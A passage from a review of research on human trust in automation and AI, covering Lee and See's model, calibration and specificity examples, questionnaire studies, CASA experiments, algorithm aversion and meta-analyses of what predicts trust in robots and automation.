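According to Lee and See, people turn information into trust through three processes. The analytic process is deliberate reasoning from evidence. A driver might recall how often the system has braked late and weigh the convenience against the risk. Lee and See think this process better describes how much people ought to trust something than how they come to trust it, since even experts seldom make such calculations.

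The analogical process is less demanding. People put a machine into a category, or apply a rule, and trust it as much as they trust other things of that kind. A driver may trust her new car's system because the same company made her last car, or because a friend likes the system. In one of the experiments Lee and See cite, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated how often they occurred counteracted the effect. This kind of trust can collapse when a situation is abnormal or the category turns out to be wrong.

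In the affective process, trust depends on emotion. A driver feels alarmed when the car brakes late, and trusts it less before she has worked out what happened. Lee and See consider this the most important of the three processes, because feelings influence reasoning more than the reverse, and because feelings can guide people when they have no time to calculate and no rule applies. Zuboff interviewed a boiler operator who used to judge the fire by its colour and sound. He said he felt uncomfortable when a computer system took him away from the fire, and he lost that information.

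Lee and See's main evidence that feelings influence trust more than reasoning does comes from gambling experiments. Before healthy participants could say which choices were risky, they had begun to avoid them and to sweat slightly when about to make one. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex did much worse at the task, although they could still reason. This supports a role for emotion in decisions, but the participants were choosing between gambles, not deciding whether to trust a machine.

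A display can present accurate information in a form that affects only one of the three processes, and details unrelated to quality can still change trust. Lee and See report that a formal photograph of the author increased readers' trust in a research article, while an informal one reduced it.

### The loop from trust to reliance

In Lee and See's diagram, whether someone intends to use a machine depends on her trust in it, combined with workload, self-confidence, perceived risk and the effort of switching it on. Even if she intends to use it, she may set it up wrongly. If she does use it, its behaviour depends partly on outside conditions such as the weather, and a display shows her some of the results. Her trust changes as she interprets them, which in turn affects whether she intends to use the machine again.

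Because of this loop, a small initial difference in how readily two operators trust machines can become a large difference in trust. If one turns the automation on and the other works by hand, the first can come to trust it more while the second remains distrustful, as in Gao and Lee's simulation.

The loop can also produce too much trust. Someone who trusts a machine checks it less, misses some of its faults, and so thinks better of it than it deserves. Lee and See cite experiments in which people with other tasks often missed the failures of a highly reliable system, while people who only had to watch a system caught nearly all of them. Experienced pilots did no better when they had several tasks. After ten minutes of doing the monitoring by hand, people were substantially better at detecting later failures. *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (Li, 2025) used a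 driving simulator to compare automated driving systems that were 50%, 75% and 100% reliable. With more reliable systems, people had more trust but were less aware of what was happening around them.

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman reported a result in 1993 that is harder to fit into this account. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency detected 53.4% of failures, while low scorers detected only 18.7%. If trust reduces checking, people who are generally inclined to trust automation should miss more failures. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do. Alternatively, a general attitude towards automation may have little to do with how someone watches a particular display.

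### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use several terms besides calibration to describe how well trust matches a machine's capability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds that capability, which can lead to misuse, and distrust is trust that falls short of it, which can lead to disuse. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Functional specificity is how far a person judges each function or mode separately, rather than trusting the whole system equally. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in capability over time or between situations.

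A person's trust can be right on average and still be a poor guide. Suppose three drivers rate their trust in each of a car's four driver assistance functions from 0 to 100. The numbers are invented, and the second column shows the percentage of situations each function handles correctly.

| Function | Capability | Ana's trust | Ben's trust | Cara's trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping distance in moving traffic | 95 | 70 | 75 | 85 |
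| Staying in lane | 90 | 70 | 74 | 80 |
| Reading speed signs | 55 | 70 | 67 | 45 |
| Stopping for stationary vehicles | 40 | 70 | 64 | 30 |
| Average | 70 | 70 | 70 | 60 |

On average, Ana's and Ben's trust is perfectly calibrated and Cara's is too low. But Ana has no functional specificity, because she trusts the car as a whole. Her trust is 30 points too high for stopping for stationary vehicles and 25 points too low for keeping distance. Ben distinguishes between the functions, but his resolution is poor, because his trust varies by only 11 points while capability varies by 55. Cara's trust is 10 points too low for every function, but in each case it is closer to the car's capability than Ana's or Ben's. If each driver leaves a function on whenever their trust in it is above 60, Ana and Ben will use all four functions, while Cara will use only the two that work well.

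The same thing can happen over time. If the radar handles 95% of situations in dry weather and 60% in heavy rain, and a tenth of the driving is in heavy rain, it handles 91.5% on average. A driver whose trust stays at 91.5% is right on average but overtrusts the radar by 31.5 percentage points in heavy rain. Training can help. Air traffic controllers trusted decision aids more appropriately after learning in which situations the aids were reliable.

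Measurement is harder than the example suggests. Nobody knows whether a trust rating of 70 corresponds to a machine that is right 70% of the time, so researchers can't simply subtract one number from the other. Measuring resolution and specificity avoids part of this problem, because a researcher can check whether a person trusts a better function more than a worse one without knowing what level of reliability each rating corresponds to.

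### Do people's ratings separate into three?

Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment gave an early sign that people distinguish the bases. Operators of the simulated plant rated their trust on three scales, one for each basis. Changes in the plant's performance explained more of the variation in the performance ratings than in the other two, while the presence of a fault mostly affected the process ratings.

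Eric Chancey and colleagues later made a questionnaire for the three bases by relabelling parts of an older one. Questions about reliability became the measure of performance, questions about understanding became process, and questions about faith became purpose. *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (2023) gives a version for a robot that stacks blocks. A performance item asks whether the robot reliably completes its task, and a process item asks whether it is easy to follow why the robot did the task that way. Another process item is about predicting how the robot will perform in future, although the questionnaire's heading lists predictability under performance.

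Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, tested this questionnaire together with the widely used checklist by Jian and colleagues. They combined data from four experiments in which 129 students used a simple flight simulator. The students kept a target centred with a joystick while an imperfect alarm helped them watch the engine gauges. Because the students rated their trust more than once, the researchers could separate changes in one student's ratings from differences between students.

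Performance, process and purpose appeared as three distinct factors on the Chancey scale, and trust and distrust appeared as separate factors on the Jian checklist. But the two questionnaires were only weakly related. Jian's trust factor predicted all three of Chancey's factors, with small to medium effects, while the distrust factor predicted none of them. Yamani and colleagues conclude that studies based on Lee and See's theory shouldn't use the Jian checklist to measure trust, because its distrust items may measure something else.

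The choice of questionnaire can therefore change a study's result. In one of the four experiments, students with more tasks reported greater trust on the Jian checklist but about the same trust on the Chancey scale. In *Measuring trust*, Alsaid, Li and colleagues (2023) collected 46 trust questionnaires, with 626 items in all. According to Razin (2023), some such questionnaires have been validated much better than others.

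The three factors support Lee and See's distinctions, but they don't show that the third factor is purpose, because a student can have faith in an alarm without knowing why someone built it. All 129 students also came from one university's experiments with one simple kind of alarm.

Another of the four experiments gives somewhat better evidence that the three ratings measure different things. When the joystick task became harder, students gave the alarm lower ratings for performance and process but not for purpose, which suggests that the ratings can change separately. The harder task hadn't made the alarm any less reliable, so the performance ratings also seem to reflect more than the alarm's actual performance.

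*Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) reports that, in a different questionnaire, items on performance and process formed a single factor when people rated their initial trust in automated driving, while purpose remained separate. Lee and See could explain this by saying that people who haven't yet used a system have little separate knowledge of what it does and how it works. To test that explanation, researchers would have to ask the same people again after they had learned more about one than the other.

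Yamani and colleagues also describe Chancey's analysis of how false alarms affect whether people respond to a signal. The effect appeared to run through performance, then process, then purpose, as one would expect if people infer process from the performance they see, and purpose from process. However, the same people rated all three, and the researcher largely chose their order, as in the path diagrams of technology adoption.

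### Understanding on the railway

Students in an experiment seldom have time to learn how a system works, so people who have used one for years provide better evidence on process. The field study of rail operators, which seemed to give predictability a larger role than the plant experiments did, covered 21 signallers at four British signalling centres. All had at least five years' experience of Automatic Route Setting, which sets the routes for trains from the timetable and decides which late trains should go first. It doesn't show in advance which route it will choose, so signallers have to judge when to step in. An observer recorded what each signaller was doing every five seconds for 90 minutes, and afterwards the signaller rated 19 statements about the system.

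The signallers who stepped in least were more likely to say that they trusted the system and understood how it worked and why it made its decisions. They also gave higher ratings for its feedback and for one statement each about reliability, predictability and faith. None of the three statements about competence distinguished the groups. The researchers concluded that understanding may matter more in real safety-critical systems than the reliability and competence that laboratory studies emphasize.

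The data don't fully support this conclusion. All the signallers agreed that the system performs well in normal conditions, so their answers to that statement can't distinguish those who step in often from those who don't. The system's competence may still be why they use it at all. The comparison of high and low groups also involved only 13 people. With 19 statements and three kinds of behaviour, the researchers made at least 57 comparisons, of which about three would reach significance by chance. They found nine significant results, seven of them for stepping in, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, but it could explain some individual results.

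Trust had no detectable relation to how much time signallers spent monitoring, although the loop in Lee and See's model predicts that people who trust automation more will monitor it less. However, signallers who spent more time on things other than signalling thought the system was easier to understand and had more confidence in its doubtful decisions. Even these signallers monitored the trains closely, and the longest that any signaller spent away from the workstation was just under three minutes.

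Understanding might matter on the railway and not in a laboratory because the railway system's bad decisions can be predicted. The route-setting system follows a timetable and rules, so a signaller who understands them can foresee a bad decision and leave the good ones alone. In the flight simulator experiments, as in many others, the failures were random, so knowing how the alarm worked couldn't help a student predict the next one.

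### Predictions with little testing

Researchers have often tested some parts of the model, such as the loss of trust after faults and its slow recovery. They have seldom tested whether trust based on one thing is more fragile than equally strong trust based on several. To do so, they could show one group only a system's past results and explain its workings and purpose to another, then adjust the results until both groups trusted the system equally. Both groups would then see the same failure. If Lee and See are right, the second group should lose less trust.

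Few studies have directly tested whether feelings influence trust in machines more than reasoning does, partly because a trust rating doesn't show whether feeling or reasoning produced it. There is also little evidence on coherence, the idea that trust suffers when what people know about a system's purpose conflicts with what they know about its process. Researchers report average trust far more often than resolution, even though an average can mislead, as the drivers in the example show.

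Lee and See wrote that making automation more capable can make it harder to understand, and that this trade-off deserved study. A simpler, less capable system might lead to better results if people knew when to rely on it. Lee and See also noted that nobody had studied groups who share responsibility for a machine. Each member has to judge the machine, and also whether the others' trust in it is appropriate, which they call "meta trust".

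### Trust between responsive partners

John Lee later revised the model with Erin Chiou in *Trusting Automation* (Chiou and Lee, 2021). They argue that the older approach, which mostly assumed that one person supervises one machine with a fixed job, has become too narrow because automation is more capable and hierarchies at work are flatter. In their view, designers should support a continuing process of trusting, in which the person and the machine respond to each other, rather than try to maximize trust or merely calibrate it.

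Chiou and Lee call this quality responsivity. A cruise control would be slightly responsive if it detected that a driver always brakes early in rain and began to leave a longer gap. Responsivity changes the problem of calibration, which assumes that a machine has a certain level of capability for trust to match. If the system adapts to each driver, how well it works depends partly on her behaviour, which depends on her trust.

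The difficulty is measuring responsivity. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems* (this is Jessica Lee, not John Lee), define it as the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations, and say that they know of no instrument for assessing it. They propose five working criteria:

- Ability: the machine has the resources for its task and says in good time when it lacks them.
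- Human-centredness: it anticipates the person's needs and notices when she has missed something.
- Collaboration: it is clear who does what, and the machine takes the initiative when appropriate.
- Contextualization: the machine keeps track of its surroundings and of changes in its own capabilities.
- Prioritization: it puts shared goals first, even when they conflict with those of the person using it.

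The evidence for these criteria is still thin. The researchers drew up fifteen issues from their own expertise, grouped them into five, and then searched the literature for support. They found plenty, but a search that returns 2,981 titles on subjects like adaptability and trust would probably turn up some support for almost any reasonable list. Researchers were still working on measurement in 2025. Lee (2025), in *Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed*, counts the Jian and Chancey questionnaires among those designed for one-way trust in a supervised machine.

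The last criterion also shows that responsivity and trust can conflict. Suppose a military system follows the commander's goals when they differ from those of the soldier using it. The system meets the criterion, but the soldier has good reason to trust it less, at least by Lee and See's definition, because it may not help her reach her own goals.

### Inferring hidden qualities from cues

Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, keep the older question of how people judge a system and try to describe the judgement in more detail. They argue that Lee and See, like Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, explain what follows once people regard something as trustworthy, but not how they reach that opinion. Their trustworthiness assessment model borrows from psychological research on how people judge each other's personalities. For example, people can't see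 a stranger's extraversion directly, so they infer it from signs such as talkativeness and colourful clothes.

In the same way, a system's actual trustworthiness is hidden, and users infer it from cues such as the system's answers, a published accuracy figure, the look of the screen or a company's logo. For the inference to be accurate, the cue must be relevant, meaning that it indicates trustworthiness, and it must be available to the user. The user must then detect it and give it the right weight. On the Royal Majesty, the "DR" on the GPS display was relevant and available, but the officers made no use of it. A humanlike appearance is easy to notice and can raise trust, but it is not a relevant cue, because designers can give it to a good or a bad system.

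A calculation shows why both sides matter. Suppose users judge a set of systems by one cue, which correlates at 0.8 with the systems' actual trustworthiness and at 0.5 with the users' opinions. If nothing else connects opinions to trustworthiness, the two will correlate at only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. A better cue can't raise this above 0.5 unless users also rely on it more.

Many cues come from other people. A developer tests a system and publishes an accuracy figure, a certification body uses that figure to award a label, and a manager buys the system because of the label. An employee who then sees the system is relying on several earlier judgements. Schlicker and colleagues call these secondary cues and point out that each reflects the standards of whoever produced it. An employee who cares about privacy may take a label to mean that the system protects her data, even though the certifiers mainly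 checked its accuracy.

The model also leads Schlicker and colleagues to criticize the term "calibrated trust". Researchers have used it to mean an accurate opinion of a system, a match between trust and the system's accuracy, and correctly accepting and rejecting its answers. Schlicker and colleagues would give these different names. They also separate an accurate judgement from a justified one. A driver may overtrust a radar that has developed a fault with no noticeable signs, even though she has made good use of every cue she had. She needs a warning light, since further training wouldn't help her.

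Schlicker and colleagues somewhat overstate their claim to fill a gap. Lee and See's diagram already includes displays, reputation and gossip as sources of information, and their account of inference between levels is partly about how people judge what they can't see. The newer model adds a way to find out where a judgement went wrong. Researchers could keep a system the same and change whether a cue is available or how noticeable it is, then see whether users' opinions become more accurate. So far the model is conceptual, and Schlicker and colleagues offer no experiment of their own.

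Schlicker and colleagues' definition of actual trustworthiness, which depends on the user's standards as well as on the system, is the hardest part to accept. It makes sense in some cases. If a program for detecting skin cancer is right for 95% of cases on light skin and 80% on dark skin, and a patient with light skin and a patient with dark skin both require 90%, the program is trustworthy only for the patient with light skin. But Schlicker and colleagues accept that users can also make a system more trustworthy by lowering their standards. On this definition, the program is trustworthy for both patients if a careless doctor accepts 70% accuracy, although the program hasn't changed and the patient with dark skin is no safer.

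## Whether people trust machines as they trust people

Most of the models described so far borrow from research on trust between people. Muir took her stages from studies of couples, and Mayer, Davis and Schoorman described trust between people at work. Borrowing from this research makes sense only if people respond to a machine roughly as they would to a person doing the same job. Psychologists have tested this since the 1990s, and the results differ between parts of trust.

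### Politeness to computers

*The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) makes the boldest claim for similarity. It argues that people respond to computers and television much as they respond to real people and places, even when they think doing so is unreasonable. Reeves and Nass took published findings about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and ran the experiments again. Researchers call the resulting line of work Computers Are Social Actors (CASA).

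The best-known experiment tested whether people are polite to computers. When someone asks "How am I doing?", people usually answer more kindly than if a third party had asked about that person. Reeves and Nass had 22 experienced computer users take a lesson from a computer that displayed only text and buttons. It presented twenty facts, such as the percentage of American teenagers who kiss on a first date, and asked after each one how much the participant already knew. Participants believed their answers affected what came next, but everyone saw the same facts in the same order. The computer then gave them a test, marked it, and displayed a message praising its own performance.

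Half the participants then evaluated the computer on the same machine, and half on another machine across the room. They rated how well 22 adjectives, including "accurate", "competent" and "friendly", described the session. Those who answered on the same machine gave more positive ratings on 20 of the 22. Their ratings also varied less, as one would expect if politeness had hidden some differences of opinion. Reeves and Nass got the same result when they replaced the second computer with a paper questionnaire, and again when the computer spoke.

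Afterwards, every participant denied that they would ever change an answer to be polite to a computer, and none reported thinking of the programmer. Those who had used two machines assumed that the same person had programmed both, so politeness towards a programmer should have affected their answers on either machine. Reeves and Nass concluded that the response was automatic and attributed it to evolution. They argued that for nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so people still treat anything that does so as a person unless they make an effort not to.

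This experiment compared one computer with another and had no human tutor, so it could show that people apply a social rule to computers, but not that they apply it as strongly as they do to people. It also measured politeness rather than trust, though the two are hard to separate in practice because "accurate" and "competent" resemble items on trust questionnaires. If the effect still exists, a company that asks for ratings inside a chatbot's own window will get more favorable ratings than an independent survey would.

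### The effect thirty years later

The effect may no longer exist, at least for desktop computers. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment in the Netherlands, following the original scripts. In the version published in 1994, with about ten people in each group, the average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on a different one, a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations, which is twice the usual threshold for a large effect. Among Heyselaar's 132 participants, both averages were 5.7. A sample of this size rules out an effect close to the original one, but not a small effect in either direction.

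Heyselaar's explanation is novelty. In the early 1990s, even daily computer users mostly wrote documents and emails, so a computer that commented on its own work was new to them. Heyselaar also cites studies in which children learned more from a robot tutor at first but not after three weeks, and people's ratings of a chatbot "friend" fell with each conversation. If novelty is the cause, people may also stop responding socially to today's chatbots once they get used to them.

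Heyselaar suggests that both groups may have been polite. People now tend to assume that computers are connected, so those who moved to the second computer may have felt that the first would still "know" what they said. The results fit this explanation. If politeness had disappeared, both groups should have resembled the 1994 group that gave an average of 4.5 on a different computer. Instead, both came close to the 1994 group that had been polite, and the spread of their answers was also closer to that group's. This is weak evidence, since Dutch participants in 2022 may simply have liked the lesson more than Stanford students did in 1994. A group answering on paper might have helped to settle the question, but Heyselaar left that condition out because the change from screen to paper could itself affect the ratings.

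Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, found that people behaved differently in a text conversation with a computer than in one with a person. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants tried harder to please or engage an interviewer presented as human than a computer interviewer. *One size fits all?* (2026) describes an attempt to use a test of everyday considerateness with robots. Participants treated the robots less considerately than humans, even after the researchers adapted the test.

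These findings may not apply to chatbots. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that the CASA experiments typically involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules, whereas a chatbot may remember its users and adapt to them. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) describes a proposal that, with enough experience, people stop applying the rules they use with other people and apply rules they have learned from machines. Someone who never says "please" to a chatbot but always checks its sources may be following such rules.

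### Intentions, reciprocity and the order of events

Lee and See accept that people respond socially to technology, but name three ways trust in a machine differs from trust in a person.

Lee and See think trust between people depends most on qualities such as loyalty and benevolence, which require intentions. Machines have no intentions, but Lee and See expected people to attribute motives to them more often as the machines became more sophisticated and began to speak.

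Trust in a machine also isn't reciprocal. Two colleagues know they are forming opinions of each other, and each may behave well to earn the other's trust. An operator has no reason to do this with a pump, because a pump doesn't form opinions of its operator.

The last difference is the order in which trust develops, since people may learn a machine's purpose before they see how it behaves. But Lee and See don't consider this difference fundamental, because trust between people sometimes develops in the same order. Members of a temporary team, for example, have to trust each other at once. The differences that matter most are therefore intentions and reciprocity.

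Lee and See also cite a brain imaging study in which people played a repeated game of cooperation. When the other player cooperated, one region at the front of the brain became active whether that player was a human or a computer, while a deeper region responded only to humans. This fits the idea that trust in people and trust in machines overlap but differ, though activity in these regions can't show whether a player felt trust or was just pleased to be winning.

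### One controller, two descriptions

A good way to test reciprocity is to keep the machine the same and change only what people believe about it. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), in *The dynamics of trust*, did this with a simulated pasteurization plant similar to Muir's. Operators could hand over the pump to an automatic controller in one condition, and to what they thought was another operator in the other. The same automatic controller took over the pump in both conditions, so any difference between them had to come from the operators' beliefs.

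The operators' trust developed similarly whether they thought their partner was a human or a machine, and in both cases it fell quickly when the partner's performance got worse. They handed over control of the pump more often when they trusted the partner more, but this link was weaker when they thought the partner was human.

The second experiment helps to explain why. With a supposed human partner, the decision also depended on how trustworthy the operators thought they seemed to that partner, and those who thought they seemed untrustworthy were more likely to hand over the pump. Their view of how they seemed made no difference with the automatic controller.

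Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest that people feel solely responsible when they work with a machine but feel they share responsibility with a human partner. An operator who leaves a bad controller running has nobody else to blame, so she decides mainly by how good she thinks it is. With a colleague, she may also consider whether he thinks he would do the job better, or whether he would be offended if she took back control.

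Lee and Moray's rule, in which people compare their trust with their self-confidence, seems to suit machines better than colleagues. A rule for colleagues would also need to include what a person thinks her colleague thinks of her. This might also matter with a chatbot that remembers a user's mistakes and comments on her work, but only if she cares about its apparent opinion. The pump experiments can't test this because people don't expect a pump controller to have an opinion of them.

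### Why an error may cost a machine more

In 2002, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that people expect automated aids to be nearly perfect, as they would a calculator, while accepting that a good colleague sometimes makes mistakes. They called this expectation the perfect automation schema. They had students do a visual detection task with help from an automated or a human aid. As Lee and See report, people said they preferred automated aids but were more likely to disuse them than human ones. The schema can explain both results, because people who expect a machine to be nearly perfect will prefer it before they have tried it and notice its errors more afterwards.

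*Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust*, a 2007 review by Madhavan and Wiegmann, gives a general account of how the two kinds of trust differ. In this account, people expect other people to be fallible and machines to be almost perfect, so people lose more trust in a machine than in a person after the same error. Later research on "algorithm aversion" took up a similar idea. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms were still the better choice.

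High expectations explain only part of this. Suppose a user expects an automated adviser to be right 99% of the time and a human adviser 85%, and each then gets 17 out of 20 answers right. The human has met the user's expectations, while the machine has fallen 14 percentage points short, so she should lose more trust in the machine. But if she only corrected her expectations, she would end up trusting the two equally. Explaining why she would then choose the human requires another assumption, for example that she sees the machine's error as a sign of a fault that will recur but expects a person to learn from the mistake.

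The steeper loss of trust in machines doesn't appear everywhere. Operators in the pump experiments lost trust quickly in both human and machine partners. On physical tasks, people sometimes trust a robot less than a human teammate at the start, then lose more trust in the human after a mistake. This contradicts the idea that people always expect perfection from machines, but it fits the reasoning behind the schema, because people have more trust to lose in the partner they expected more from.

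How much an error reduces a user's trust in a chatbot should therefore depend on what the user expected. A lawyer who thinks of the chatbot as a kind of legal database may stop using it after one invented case, while a colleague who has heard that chatbots invent things may look up the citation and keep using it.

### Humanlike agents and slower loss of trust

If people forgive humans more easily because they expect less of them, a machine that seems human might also lose trust more slowly. In *Almost Human*, de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) tested this in three experiments. Participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable.

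Trust held up better when the agent was more humanlike, especially under greater uncertainty. But most of the difference between agents disappeared when they also tried to repair trust in a humanlike way, as a person might by apologizing. A computer may therefore be able to keep people's trust after a mistake without looking human, if it responds as a person would.

People may lose trust in a humanlike agent more slowly because they expect less of it, as the perfect automation schema implies, or because they are reluctant to judge it harshly, as Reeves and Nass would predict. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking participants, before the first piece of advice, how many errors they expect. If people expect equally good advice from the computer and the avatar but still lose trust in the avatar more slowly, low expectations can't be the reason.

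de Visser and colleagues call the slower loss "trust resilience", which makes it sound like an advantage. In their experiments, however, the advice really was getting worse, so the people who kept their trust longest were slowest to notice or accept it. Resilience helps when a good system makes an isolated mistake, because it stops people from abandoning the system too early. When a system has become unreliable, the same resilience leads to misuse. A designer who adds a friendly face can't choose to have only the first effect.

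### When people prefer an AI

Studies of whether people prefer AI or humans have covered many kinds of task, from medical diagnosis to restaurant service. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a 2025 meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, tries to explain why people prefer AI for some tasks and humans for others. It sorts 93 kinds of decision by how capable AI seems at making them and how much they call for personalization, or attention to someone's individual circumstances.

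The table shows people's average preference for the AI over the human, in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean that they preferred the human. The first column of results divides the decisions at the median of each property. The other columns show whether a few extreme results or weaker studies affected the pattern.

| Kind of decision | Divided at the median | Without 8 extreme results | Higher-quality studies only |
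|---|---|---|---|
| AI more capable, little personalization | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| AI more capable, much personalization | −0.36 | −0.43 | −0.39 |
| AI less capable, much personalization | −0.40 | −0.36 | −0.44 |
| AI less capable, little personalization | −0.70 | −0.47 | −0.67 |

People preferred AI only when it seemed capable and the decision needed little personalization. Perceived capability raised the average preference for AI from −0.70 to 0.20 for impersonal decisions but made almost no difference for personal ones. This helps to explain why Li, Lai and Wang found only a small average preference for humans in their own pooled analysis, which combined tasks where people want the AI with tasks where they don't.

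A simpler idea, that people want machines for logical tasks and humans for emotional ones, explained preferences less well. When the researchers replaced one or both of the original properties with how analytical or emotional a decision was, they could no longer reliably identify where people prefer AI.

Even in the conditions that favour AI most, people don't reliably prefer it. For capable AI and impersonal decisions, the analysis that divides decisions at the median predicts that 80% of new studies would find a preference between −0.26 and 0.66, so many would find that people prefer the human. The studies measured attitudes as well as behaviour, and a preference isn't the same as trust. A patient may trust a program's diagnosis and still want to hear it from a doctor.

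The newest studies in the analysis date from 2022, so it provides little evidence about conversations with current language models. A chatbot can ask about a patient's history and tailor its answer to her, which may weaken the belief that AI can't deal with personal circumstances. But people may also want a human for reasons that tailoring doesn't address.

People tend to trust AI moral advisers less than human ones, and they are especially wary of utilitarian advice, which aims at the greatest total benefit. They also distrust such advice from humans, so they apply at least one of the same standards to both. However, they expect AI to be more utilitarian than humans, which could put an AI adviser at a disadvantage before it gives any advice.

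### What carries over from trust between people

Research on trust between people can help check which of its causes could also apply to machines. *How and why humans trust* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) pooled 338 works published between 1974 and 2018. In the experiments, the best predictors of how trustworthy people found someone were that person's reputation and how close the two people were. This ranking is uncertain because only 60 of the 2,185 effects came from experiments, and the same team has studied the causes of trust in robots and AI separately. Reputation and closeness are still useful to compare because only closeness requires a relationship.

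Reputation affects trust in machines much as it affects trust in people. The gossip about false alarms that Lee and See describe changed how quickly people responded to warnings, just as gossip about a colleague might change how seriously people take him. People can be influenced by what others say about an alarm without believing it has a mind. Track records also affect trust in both people and machines. People trust a partner more when it performs well and less when its performance drops, and this happened in the pump experiments with both descriptions of the controller.

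People tend to like others whose personality resembles their own, and Lee and See report a similar effect with software. Dominant users tend to prefer a program that tells them "You should definitely do this", while submissive users prefer "Perhaps you should do this". Wording alone can produce this effect, so chatbots, which can adapt their style to each user, could easily make their advice more welcome without improving it.

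Closeness is less likely to carry over from people to machines, because it normally involves two people who each care what the other thinks. In Lewandowsky and colleagues' second experiment, operators considered their partner's opinion only when they thought the partner was human. Some users form emotional bonds with chatbots, so a machine that converses may produce something like closeness, even though a pump controller could not.

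Benevolence and integrity carry over from trust in people to trust in machines only if the user believes that the machine or its maker has intentions towards her. Researchers who borrow a model of trust between people can therefore use its predictions about competence and reputation for almost any machine, but they can use its predictions about goodwill only for users who believe this.

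## What meta-analyses say about the causes of trust, from 2011

Hancock and colleagues, who pooled the research on trust between people in 2023, began pooling research on trust in robots in 2011. They and others have since done the same for automation and AI. They aim to find out which antecedents matter most. An antecedent is a factor that researchers treat as a cause or predictor of trust, such as a robot's reliability or a user's age.

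### How pooling works

A meta-analysis averages effect sizes, such as correlations or standardized differences, from separate studies, usually giving larger studies more weight. Suppose the correlation between a robot's reliability and people's trust in it is 0.10 in a study of 50 people, 0.30 in a study of 100 and 0.50 in a study of 250. The plain average is 0.30, but weighting by the number of people gives 0.40.

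Studies are heterogeneous if their results differ by more than chance would produce. The true correlation then probably depends on the machine, the task or the users. Researchers often report I², the share of the variation between studies that chance doesn't explain. An I² of 75% counts as high, and in research on trust in AI it is often above 90%.

When studies differ widely, a precise average can be a poor guide to any particular case. Yu pooled 104 articles on trust in AI and found an average correlation of 0.24 between the AI's performance and trust. The 95% confidence interval, which shows how uncertain the average is, runs from 0.18 to 0.30. The 80% credibility interval, which shows how much the true correlation varies between settings, runs from −0.09 to 0.56. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, then in about one setting in six, better performance goes with less trust.

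Most pooled correlations in this research are modest. The first meta-analysis of trust in robots found an average correlation of 0.26 between trust and all the factors studied. Squaring it gives about 0.07, so a typical factor accounts for about 7% of the variance in trust. Experiments usually report d instead, which is the difference between two group means in standard deviations. With groups of equal size, a d of 0.71 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33, or 11% of the variance.

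### Robots in 2011

Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, describe two military robots that soldiers treated very differently. One bomb disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon and awarded it promotions and Purple Hearts. Soldiers in Iraq never used SWORD, a combat support robot, in the field, because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they didn't trust it to be safe.

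Hancock and colleagues collected 29 studies published between 1996 and 2010 to find out what affects trust in robots. Ten had usable correlations and eleven had usable experimental results. The researchers grouped the factors into human, robot and environmental ones, with theLAST group including the task and the team. They divided the robot factors into performance, such as reliability and false alarms, and attributes, such as personality, how close the robot is to the user and how human it seems.

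| Factors | Average correlation with trust (studies) | Average d in experiments (studies) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.26 (10) | 0.71 (11) |
| Robot | 0.24 (8) | 0.67 (8) |
| Robot's performance | 0.34 (5) | 0.71 (2) |
| Robot's attributes | 0.03 (5) | 0.47 (8) |
| Environment | 0.11 (4) | 0.47 (5) |
| Human | 0.09 (7) | −0.02 (2) |

The robot's performance ranked first in both columns, and Hancock and colleagues concluded that designers can influence trust most by changing it. But only two experiments had tested performance, with 554 participants in total and similar effects of 0.71 and 0.74.

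The results of the five studies behind the correlation of 0.34 varied much more. The variance reported for them is so large that some results must have been negative. The published confidence interval, 0.25 to 0.43, accounts for sampling error within the studies but not for this variation between them. An interval that accounted for both would run from about −0.2 to 0.9.

The result for human factors is even weaker. The two experiments' reported effects, 0.01 and −0.88, could average −0.02 only if the second experiment had hardly any participants, so one of these numbers is probably a misprint. Hancock and colleagues warned that so few studies couldn't show that the user's characteristics are unimportant.

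Humanlike qualities are also hard to place in this ranking. Their average correlation with trust was only 0.03, but they had a medium effect in experiments. The average could be near zero because some qualities increase trust and others reduce it, and the experiments may have tested different qualities from the correlational studies.

### Automation in 2016 and robots again in 2021

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer, Chen and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to all kinds of automation. It used 164 comparisons from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16. The average effect in the comparisons was 0.48, in a measure almost identical to d, and the average correlation was 0.34.

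This time human factors clearly mattered. In the comparisons, their average effect was 0.49, nearly as large as the 0.53 for factors of the automation. In the correlations, factors of the automation were much more strongly related to trust, at 0.41 against 0.16 for human factors, or about 17% of the variance against 3%. The results may differ because experimenters can change a user's training or workload a great deal, while correlational studies often measure lasting traits that have little to do with a particular machine. There were still too few studies to estimate the effect of the environment.

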